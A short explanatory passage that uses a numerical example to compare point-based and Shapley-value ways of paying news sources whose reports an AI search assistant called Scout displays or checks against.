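The two approaches can give different results. Suppose, for illustration, that displaying a source with credit earns three points and checking a fact against it earns one. Scout displays A's report and C's table, and checks the facts against B's report, which is identical to A's. If the answer brings in 90, the points give A and C 38.6 each and B 12.9, while the Shapley value gives A and B 35 each and C 20.

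If Scout chose between A and B at random, each would be paid 25.7 on average over many answers, and C would still get 38.6. If its search ranking always put A first, B would keep getting 12.9 for the same reporting. The collective's rules would then need to correct for the ranking, or B would have to persuade Yahoo to change it.
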